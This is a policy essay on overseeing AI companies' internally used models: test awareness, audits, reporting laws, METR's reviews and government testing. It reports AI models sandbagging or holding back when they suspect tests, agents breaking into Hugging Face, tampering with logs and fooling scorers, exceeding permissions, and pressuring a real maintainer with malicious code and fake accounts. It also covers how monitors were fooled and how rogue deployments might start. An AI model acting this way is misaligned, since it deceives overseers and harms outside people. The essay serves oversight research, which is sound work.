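Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, makes passing a test even weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 of 1,000 real situations but holds back whenever it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in about 29% of cases, as Mythos Preview did, and its suspicions were spread evenly, tests would miss about three of the ten, which would be tolerable. But the situations that most tempt a model to misbehave are often the most contrived, so it might recognise all ten as tests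 while taking hundreds of harmless ones to be real. The average rate of suspicion is therefore a poor guide to how much a test misses. It may also overstate the problem, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

Anthropic altered a version of Mythos Preview to try to measure this effect directly. If a model behaves worse when testers suppress its awareness of being tested, its ordinary score overstated how well it behaves. If its behaviour stays the same, the score is more credible, although testers can't be sure that they suppressed all of the awareness or left everything else unchanged.

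Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would undermine capability tests in the same way. Google DeepMind looks for it automatically in every area of risk it tests. Its staff also read transcripts from the tests on AI research and misalignment for signs that the model knew it was in a test. These checks are useful, but a company that has reason to think a model held back should not treat a low score as proof that the model lacks an ability.

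A model that passes a test should gain only the next tier of access. Monitored use by a few teams would provide the long, varied sessions that a quick test lacks, and the company could limit the damage by withholding sensitive permissions. This monitored period should count as part of the test, because that is when the most useful evidence begins to arrive, and a named person should be able to end it.

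More thorough tests would take longer. Anthropic's review took one day, and 42 days passed between the start of wide internal use and the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to the winter 2025 survey, OpenAI gave its outside testers at most two to three weeks with GPT-5. A company on Anthropic's schedule that had to finish a test of that length first would lose a third to a half of those 42 days or have to delay its announcement. Requiring only the short review before monitored use, and the longer tests before unattended work on sensitive systems, would avoid much of that delay.

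### Who decides, and who checks the decision

The people best qualified to judge a new model usually want to use it. At Anthropic, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and research was one of the main uses for the model. Nothing suggests that they acted in bad faith, but a delay immediately and visibly slows their work, while the benefit of preventing a rare incident is uncertain and may go unnoticed.

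Other companies have similar problems. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of executives.

Internal auditors could provide a check. They work for a company but report directly to its board, and they examine whether its controls work as managers say they do. Listed companies and banks commonly have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI developers could use internal auditors to check models, the systems around them, and how the company makes decisions.

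An audit of the model before internal use would check whether the tests measured what they were supposed to. An audit of the surrounding systems would check that staff without permission could not open the model and that the monitoring worked. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' chats for almost a year, a failure that a routine check of this kind might have found. An audit of decision-making would establish who approved the model, what evidence they had, and whether anyone overruled the testers. At OpenAI, auditors might have asked why on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue after a security alert in June 2026.

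Gomez and colleagues consider model audits the most direct kind of audit but also the most expensive and disruptive, and the results of these audits go out of date quickly. Model audits may be impossible for an internal model that changes every few days. Audits of decision-making cost less and stay valid for longer, because a company changes its procedures less often than its models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases. Annual auditors could not approve each model before staff used it, but they could check whether the company had followed its own rules in several past decisions.

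The auditors' independence would depend on who employs them and what they can see. An in-house team is less of a security risk but may be reluctant to criticise its employer. An outside firm is more independent but has to handle some of the company's most sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company bringing in outside specialists. The company could give those specialists access for a limited time or in a secure room. The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but it does not require an internal audit department.

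Reporting to the board removes one conflict of interest, but directors may also want the company to move quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Jonas Schuett, who warned that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An auditor could tell the board that managers had ignored a failed test, but the board would decide how to respond, and outsiders might never hear of the failure unless the company were required to report it.

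## Reporting internal models to regulators and the public

A reporting duty requires a company to tell someone outside it what its internal models can do, how staff use them and what has gone wrong. Testing alone does not give outsiders this information. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can notice when one has much weaker monitoring than the rest. It can also hold a company to what it reported if an incident later contradicts the report.

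But a report often arrives after staff have started using a model, and the official who reads it may have no power to object. Delaney and colleagues, whose guide contains one of two detailed designs for such reports, warn that reporting cannot replace technical safeguards and that its value depends on whether regulators can assess what companies send them.

### What companies have to report now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". In California, the company chooses that other schedule. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and will go to the Department of Financial Services in New York.

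Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. A model report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also describe the security measures and explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable. This is more than the American laws require, but a model that never leaves the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, might not need a report.

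All three sets of rules have separate deadlines for reporting incidents. Charnock and colleagues list the Californian and European deadlines, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives New York's.

| Rules | Regular report | Deadline for an incident | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
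| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report when a model goes on the market, with later updates | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began |

Illinois has enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists incident reporting among the main subjects of all three states' laws.

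Reporting deadlines apply only to events that count as incidents. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury that follows the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but not if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

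The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under this definition. It apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on the agents' attempts to tamper with logs and fool the scoring system. It is unclear whether those attempts deceived OpenAI in the way the law means, and whether a test of hacking counts as an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI published an account anyway, but a company that preferred to keep quiet could reasonably argue that it had no duty to report.

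The EU has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, so an incident involving a frontier model may not count if it causes no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the Code has similar wording. This would surely cover the theft of a model's weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a model breaking into somebody else's computers. The Code has an advantage for internal models because its duty to report incidents applies throughout a model's life and so can begin before release.

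A short deadline also does little if the company is slow to notice an incident. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four break-ins and could not have reported it before then.

A company that reported to California every three months would have sent about three summaries by October 2026. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can judge them only indirectly. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories complained that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They added that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what such models can do. The signatories were arguing for binding federal standards and had no access to California's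 files, so their letter is weak evidence about the quality of the summaries. In November, the Carnegie Endowment said California still needed to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic told outsiders about Model 2 and explained why it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. SB 53 does not require companies to publish that much detail, so voluntary reports give a better idea of what reporting can achieve than the reports the law requires.

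### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want one report to satisfy California, New York and the EU. They organise it around means, motive and opportunity. A model needs all three to cause serious harm on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor needs them to misuse or steal one. A developer should therefore make two safety cases, one about the model and one about insiders, with evidence on all three factors.

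| | The model | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on difficult research and coding tests; share of the company's real software tasks it can do; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more the model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Conduct when it appears to be unobserved; cheating in training; misconduct at work | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged as a concern |
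| Opportunity | Permissions; monitoring; results of attempts to defeat the controls | Number of people with each kind of access; logging; actions that need more than one person's approval |

Means, opportunity and motive differ in how long they can support a safety case. An argument that a model lacks the means will fail as models improve. An argument about opportunity depends on controls, which can fail in unforeseen ways, so the company has to keep testing them by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access may have both means and opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

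Some of the most useful evidence is known only to the developer, such as whether training has made a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Delaney and colleagues point to at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, which affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training could teach a model to leave suspicious reasoning out of the text that monitors read. A regulator would need to know about the accident to interpret a good score from a monitor.

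The guide sets a low threshold for reporting misconduct so that regulators hear about warning signs as well as disasters. When a rival's model behaves egregiously, the guide also asks each developer to explain why its own model is unlikely to do so. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, Google DeepMind would have had to explain why its agents would not do the same. Reports should include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and give a reason for any missing evidence. Without that reason, a regulator cannot tell whether a company skipped a test because the test was pointless or because the company expected a bad result.

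A developer decides when to report by asking three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? If not, it owes nothing beyond its ordinary legal duties.
2. Has something invalidated the existing safety case, or is there no safety case yet? If so, the developer sends an update within 14 days. The update is comprehensive if the old argument has largely collapsed, and otherwise covers only what has changed.
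3. If the safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report? If so, a quarterly report is due, which can mostly repeat the previous one.

The 14-day rule would give a regulator much earlier notice of a model. If the period had started when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, a report would have been due by 10 March, 28 days before the public announcement. A quarterly report might have come after the announcement, because with reports every 91 days, the chance that one falls within a given 42-day internal period is only about 46% (42 ÷ 91). Even under the 14-day rule, staff could use the model for two weeks before the regulator knew about it.

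### Three changes, three different reports

Suppose a company sent its last report on 1 March, so the next quarterly one is due on 1 June. The table shows three separate cases, each with a different change that takes effect on 10 April.

| Change | Riskier than anything released? | Safety case invalidated? | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only version of a model it already sells | Yes, because it has fewer safeguards | Partly, if the old case assumed that the model would refuse | Targeted update by 24 April |
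| A calendar tool for a coding agent | Not because of the tool | No | Possibly a line in the report on 1 June |
| Retraining that makes an agent much better at long tasks | Yes, because it is more capable | Largely | Comprehensive update by 24 April |

The helpful-only version changes what an insider can do. In the targeted update, the company would compare how much this version and public models help with weapons and hacking, state how many staff can use it, and describe how their requests are logged. The company would send most of this in a confidential annex. It could skip the update if its last report had already covered a similar helpful-only version with the same access. If it had no safety case, it would have to write a complete one.

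The calendar tool is harmless, but a different tool could give the same agent permission to edit training code. If the agent was already in scope, the company would have to submit a targeted update by 24 April, because the permission would increase the agent's opportunity to do harm. If the agent ran on a released model, the change might go unreported, because Delaney and colleagues would not let a single new tool bring a system into scope. A regulator adopting the decision tree should require companies to report such changes.

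Retraining affects every part of the argument about the model, because the model has become more capable and the evidence about its motives comes from an earlier version. A jump in capability calls for the most demanding evidence, such as uplift trials and tests in which a model tries to defeat the company's full set of controls. Two weeks is a short time for that work, so in practice the company would have to start before staff got the model, which may be the most useful effect of the deadline.

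A company could exploit an ambiguity in the third question. If a targeted update counts as a "report", the company that sent one on 24 April could put off its next quarterly report until 24 July. Smaller changes since March would then go unreported for almost five months. Keeping the quarterly dates fixed would be safer.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the 14-day update. If the company sent California its summaries on the same quarterly dates, it could wait until 1 June to report all three changes, unless one of them led to a reportable incident.

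### A standard set of questions

Delaney and colleagues ask a company to argue that its internal use is safe. Charnock and colleagues instead list questions that every company should answer, which makes it easier to compare one company with another. The questions fall into four groups:

- **Capabilities.** How do internal models relate to public ones, and where are they substantially better? How do they score on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computation for running models do they use?
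- **Usage.** What tasks do they perform? Do they usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- **Safety mitigations.** What monitoring and controls does the company use, how has it tried to defeat them, and how do the models score on tests of misalignment?
- **Governance.** What uses does the company prohibit, who has access, which behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?

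Companies may object to answering everything, so Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities: the gap between internal and public capabilities, the safeguards, the share of training changes that experts review, and the plan for responding to worrying behaviour. These are good choices. The review figure is particularly useful because a company can't easily replace it with vague reassurance. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of changes in January and 40% in June, a regulator would know to ask why the share had fallen.

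Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in a company's internal use, or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They borrow one possible definition of "significant", which is that the change invalidates a safety case. They would also require companies to report new privileged uses, which would include the agent with permission to edit training code. This rule would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting an important use by judging for itself that the risk is unchanged. It would also require more frequent reports, which Charnock and colleagues admit could tempt companies to rush them.

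Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a new chapter in each system card. A system card would explain how internal models had helped build one released product, but could omit a model used all year for research that was not tied to a release. They did not estimate how much money or staff time the report would take. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and work out who is using them for what. A regulator should know if a company cannot easily produce such a list.

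### Reporting how much research AI does

A narrower proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. The group published a detailed version in August 2026 as part of a wider blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. DiMolfetta described the proposal that October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

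The blueprint singles out AI research automation because such automation could speed up every other risk. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, agents already repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Outsiders have little evidence of how quickly this is changing, because the work happens inside the companies.

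The August design copies the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which publish quarterly accounts and must announce major events within days. AI developers would send the government a confidential filing every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how much of their research is done by AI. The rules would apply to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test would cover companies that train enormous models but sell nothing, and that could therefore escape the revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

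Filings would rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many researchers' work the agents had done, but only as a supplement, because surveys and estimates of productivity are easy to inflate or play down. Computing power is also an imperfect measure. It shows the quantity of research but not its importance, and an experiment that uses little computing power could matter more than a thousand that use a lot.

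Under the blueprint, each filing would also describe human oversight. It would cover whether people can and do intervene before an agent's output enters wider research, and whether they have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe. It would also cover whether the review rules give them material control, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for them to assess each action properly.

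A company can truthfully report that a person reviewed every change even if one engineer approved 480 changes in an eight-hour day, spending an average of one minute on each. Sampling can also miss flaws. If staff examine a random 5% of changes and a model has planted flaws in ten of them, there is only about a 40% chance that anyone looks at even one flawed change (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). The blueprint would require companies to report their sampling rates, so the government could do the same calculation.

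Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but protect a company that corrected its own mistakes in good faith. No company would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection matters because a company that expects to be punished for reporting a high level of automation has a reason not to measure it.

Other proposals include some similar measures. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that companies publish information on trends and risks in research automation, and that Congress legislate on transparency and incident reporting. A House discussion draft from June would require disclosure about frontier models, as well as a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A measure reported in September would have the Federal Trade Commission,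 the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

### What to keep confidential

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A report could reveal a new training run long before the model is released, or show competitors where in its training process a company uses AI. A detailed description of a monitor could help an insider avoid it. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving model might obtain a published report, and that companies should consider this risk when deciding what to redact.

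Publication could also speed up the race between companies. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its rivals might feel compelled to follow. This objection is stronger than the usual one about trade secrets, because the harm would fall on everyone, not only on the company that disclosed.

Different kinds of information call for different treatment:

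- A company can redact a public report to protect a specific technique. SB 53 already allows redactions in the documents that companies publish, but the company must describe and justify them as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.
- It can tell regulators at once how an internal model is related to its public ones, and tell the public after a short delay.
- It can publish computing figures in rounded or normalised form and give the exact numbers to the government.
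- It can put its defences against insiders in a confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues compare this to penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and whose results companies rarely publish.

Delayed publication, redaction and confidential annexes all have drawbacks. A six-week delay would have outlasted the whole internal stage of Mythos Preview, so the public would have learned about the model's internal use only when the company was ready to announce it. Redaction can remove evidence that readers need. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted part of the published assessment. Mowshowitz regretted this when he discussed the bottleneck finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI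 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help). A confidential annex protects a company from thieves, but a government office that holds every company's annex becomes an attractive target for theft.

Of the concerns about disclosure, reputation deserves the least protection. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to resist disclosing weak safeguards or long periods of unsupervised work, and suggest that confidentiality would make them more willing to report these. This has some merit, since METR has warned that pressure to publish may discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices. But embarrassment alone is a poor reason to keep a weakness from the public, particularly after the company has fixed it.

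Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a reasonable division between what regulators and the public would see. Regulators would get complete filings, exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and companies would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would combine the remaining information in periodic reports on the whole industry. But because only a handful of companies would be covered, officials would have to take care that readers could not work out one company's figures from the total.

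### Checking the reports, and protecting people who speak up

A regulator that sees only a company's summary cannot tell whether the summary is complete. For example, a company could accurately report that it monitors 99% of its agents' sessions, but the remaining 1% could include every session in which an agent can change training code. A summary also omits anything the company has not noticed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to notice their worst incidents.

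Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will struggle to verify reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against them later. This seems too optimistic. The reputational damage they discuss gives companies a fairly strong incentive to mislead, and a vague report contains little that anyone could later prove false. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator still has to detect them. METR has reviewed some companies' reports using internal material, though only with the companies' agreement.

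The Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. For internal models, some of that checking depends on employees. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. If a company left such warnings out of its quarterly summary, probably only someone inside the company would know.

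SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found hidden test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That law may not protect reports about much of what would worry a safety researcher, such as a monitor that misses half of what it should catch, because these problems may be legal.

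A federal law could protect more people in more states. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley planned to bring forward. The House discussion draft from June would also prohibit retaliation.

Even good legal protection for whistleblowers only helps if someone notices a problem and is willing to risk their career over it. That may become less likely as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer employees will see enough of the work to know that a company's report is wrong. Companies would then need to keep detailed records of what their agents did, and outsiders would need the right to inspect those records.

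## Outside examiners and government access to unreleased models

Outside examiners of an AI company may do any of three jobs. A reviewer reads the company's documents and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A tester experiments with the model. An auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules or the law. METR did a good deal of reviewing and testing in 2026, and governments tested models too, but auditing is much less developed.

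### Reviewing, testing and auditing

| Job | What the examiner needs | What the examiner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | The unredacted report, the data behind it and answers to questions | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion |
| Testing the model | The current version, a helpful-only version, computing power and time | At least some of what the model can do, and how it behaved in those tests |
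| Auditing compliance | A clear rule, records of decisions and of agents' activity, interviews, and a free choice of which records to check | Whether the company followed the rule in the cases examined |

A reviewer can show that an argument is weak but may never learn about evidence that the company left out. For testers, as for the company's own staff, a dangerous result is much more convincing than a reassuring one. A tester who can read the model's reasoning and measure its internal activity has a better chance of noticing that it is holding back than one who can only send prompts and see the answers.

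Even a very good test of what a model can do does not show whether the company has isolated its test environments, or whether on-call staff stop a run after a security alert. METR's *Updates* list a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June 2026. About two weeks later, Sol and a stronger prototype broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. An auditor could check a company's isolation and its response to alerts, but only against some rule, and a company with lax rules would pass easily.

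Ajeya Cotra, one of the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents after that break-in, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" the more important claims. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

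This is a strong objection to any certificate that a model is safe, but it matters less for narrower questions. Even without a science of misalignment, an auditor can find out whether a company's monitors ran on every agent's sessions last month, or who approved a model for internal use and when.

### METR's review of one risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much a reviewer can learn from documents. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to remain informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within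 three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who chose it could have meant 1% or 49%. Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

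METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers, because a heading referred to abilities that staff "don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, which could have had a similar effect. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

A more basic problem was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If models ran every experiment and analysed the results, and people only set the direction, AI could still advance much faster, with many of the same dangers.

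METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It found the company's evidence inadequate and relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A model used only inside the company has no such public record. METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, so a reviewer would need deeper access to judge Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 than to judge a released model.

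Anthropic gave METR a private supplement containing the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR could also draw on material from its earlier review of an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model (METR, 2026). Readers of the public risk report saw only a summary of the survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the rest.

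METR began its review of the evidence on Opus 4.6 on 6 March and published it on 8 May, 63 days later. The review expressly excluded the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February. By publication, Opus 4.6 was no longer the model that most needed outside review. The review did have some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey and published a second version to match.

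### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and appeared in May. They also shared private information, such as how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, the Frontier Risk Report was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far.

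METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents had the ability, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

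METR looked for evidence about agents' motives in incidents from public documents and the companies' private reports, and in cases of cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

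To test safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned these attacks in private notes, and monitors that could read the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very difficult for models of the time to defeat the monitors in the same way, because they had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. That conclusion becomes less reliable as models get better at planning without writing anything down.

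METR concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The unauthorised cooperation among OpenAI's agents in July makes that forecast look reasonable, although it was not a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started those agents itself.

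The report had weaknesses that even unusually deep access could not remove. The case for monitoring relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Companies can also affect that reasoning by accident, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

Still, the design suits internal models better than a pre-launch test does. METR examined the models each company was using at the time, whether or not the company planned to sell them, and could repeat the exercise periodically. METR considers this a much more promising way to assess misalignment than examining one model when it goes public. In October 2026, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring system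 and found several new weaknesses.

### More access, more redactions

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The table compares this assessment with two of METR's reviews of Anthropic's documents.

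| METR's work, by date of publication | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the section on automated research, May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of the section on misalignment, October | The internal version of the August risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Assessment of faster research, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

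The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on that report and expected better terms in future. When METR then got better access, Anthropic redacted much more, because METR had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, a legitimate concern that also suits its commercial interests.

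METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is as open about this as the terms allowed. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. They still have to trust METR's conclusion, which is uncertain. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

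Cotra warns that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgments like this. Giving a regulator the full version would partly fix this, because at least one body outside the company and its chosen examiner could then check the reasoning.

Even so, an examiner can use private evidence to disagree with a company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

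In October, Anthropic formalised this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its results. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members can use nearly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement is voluntary, however, and no law would stop Anthropic from ending it.

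### The federal testing framework

Government testers do not need a company's money and may have information about threats that private groups cannot get. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by 10 September, CBS News reported. Tucker (2026) also found that many details of the process were confidential, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

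The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, has a key role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The agency has rare expertise in hacking but also a possible conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computers, so when it assesses the danger of a model that finds unknown software flaws, it might also want to use that model.

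The other main federal tester is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which many people still call by its older acronym, CAISI. The centre is supposed to be independent, but the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), carried by PBS News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Political considerations could therefore affect which models the centre examines or how it presents the results.

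Nothing the government has made public settles whether the framework covers models in internal use or only those nearing release. The NSA's wish for access to "all" models might include internal ones, but it is not binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) provides better evidence, describing the administration's existing approach as, in effect, approval before release. If that is right, a model such as Anthropic's Model 2 might never be examined.

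A voluntary programme is also likely to work worst for such models. The government can make a product launch difficult, as it did with Fable 5, so companies that want to launch have good reason to cooperate. A company that plans no launch has less to lose by withholding its model. Pending federal bills would make examination compulsory, though they differ on whether government staff or independent organisations should do it.

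### Who tests first

The UK AI Security Institute has tested several of Anthropic's models, some before release. US officials have reportedly asked for US agencies to test new models before the UK institute does. A security argument for this is that the fewer organisations have a model while its dangers are still unknown, the fewer ways it can leak.

Testing one after the other takes longer. If US agencies took three weeks over a new model and the UK institute then took another three, the two tests would together last as long as Mythos Preview's whole internal stage. In practice, the institute would probably get less time or start after the company had made its main decisions. Testing at the same time would save time and let them compare results before either had influenced the other.

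A government that relies on another country's companies for access to models cannot count on that access when it is most worried. The June order against Fable 5 applied to all foreign nationals, and a similar order on an unreleased model would presumably exclude British testers.

### When a test affects other people

Outside testers can cause accidents just as companies can. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

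The maintainer was not involved in the test and had not agreed to be a target. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Yet when asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful. So a warning in the instructions is a poor safeguard, and a model's answers to ethical questions don't reliably predict what it will do during a task.

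Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but were more likely to say they were being tested. Their behaviour may have improved, or they may have attacked less because they recognised the test.

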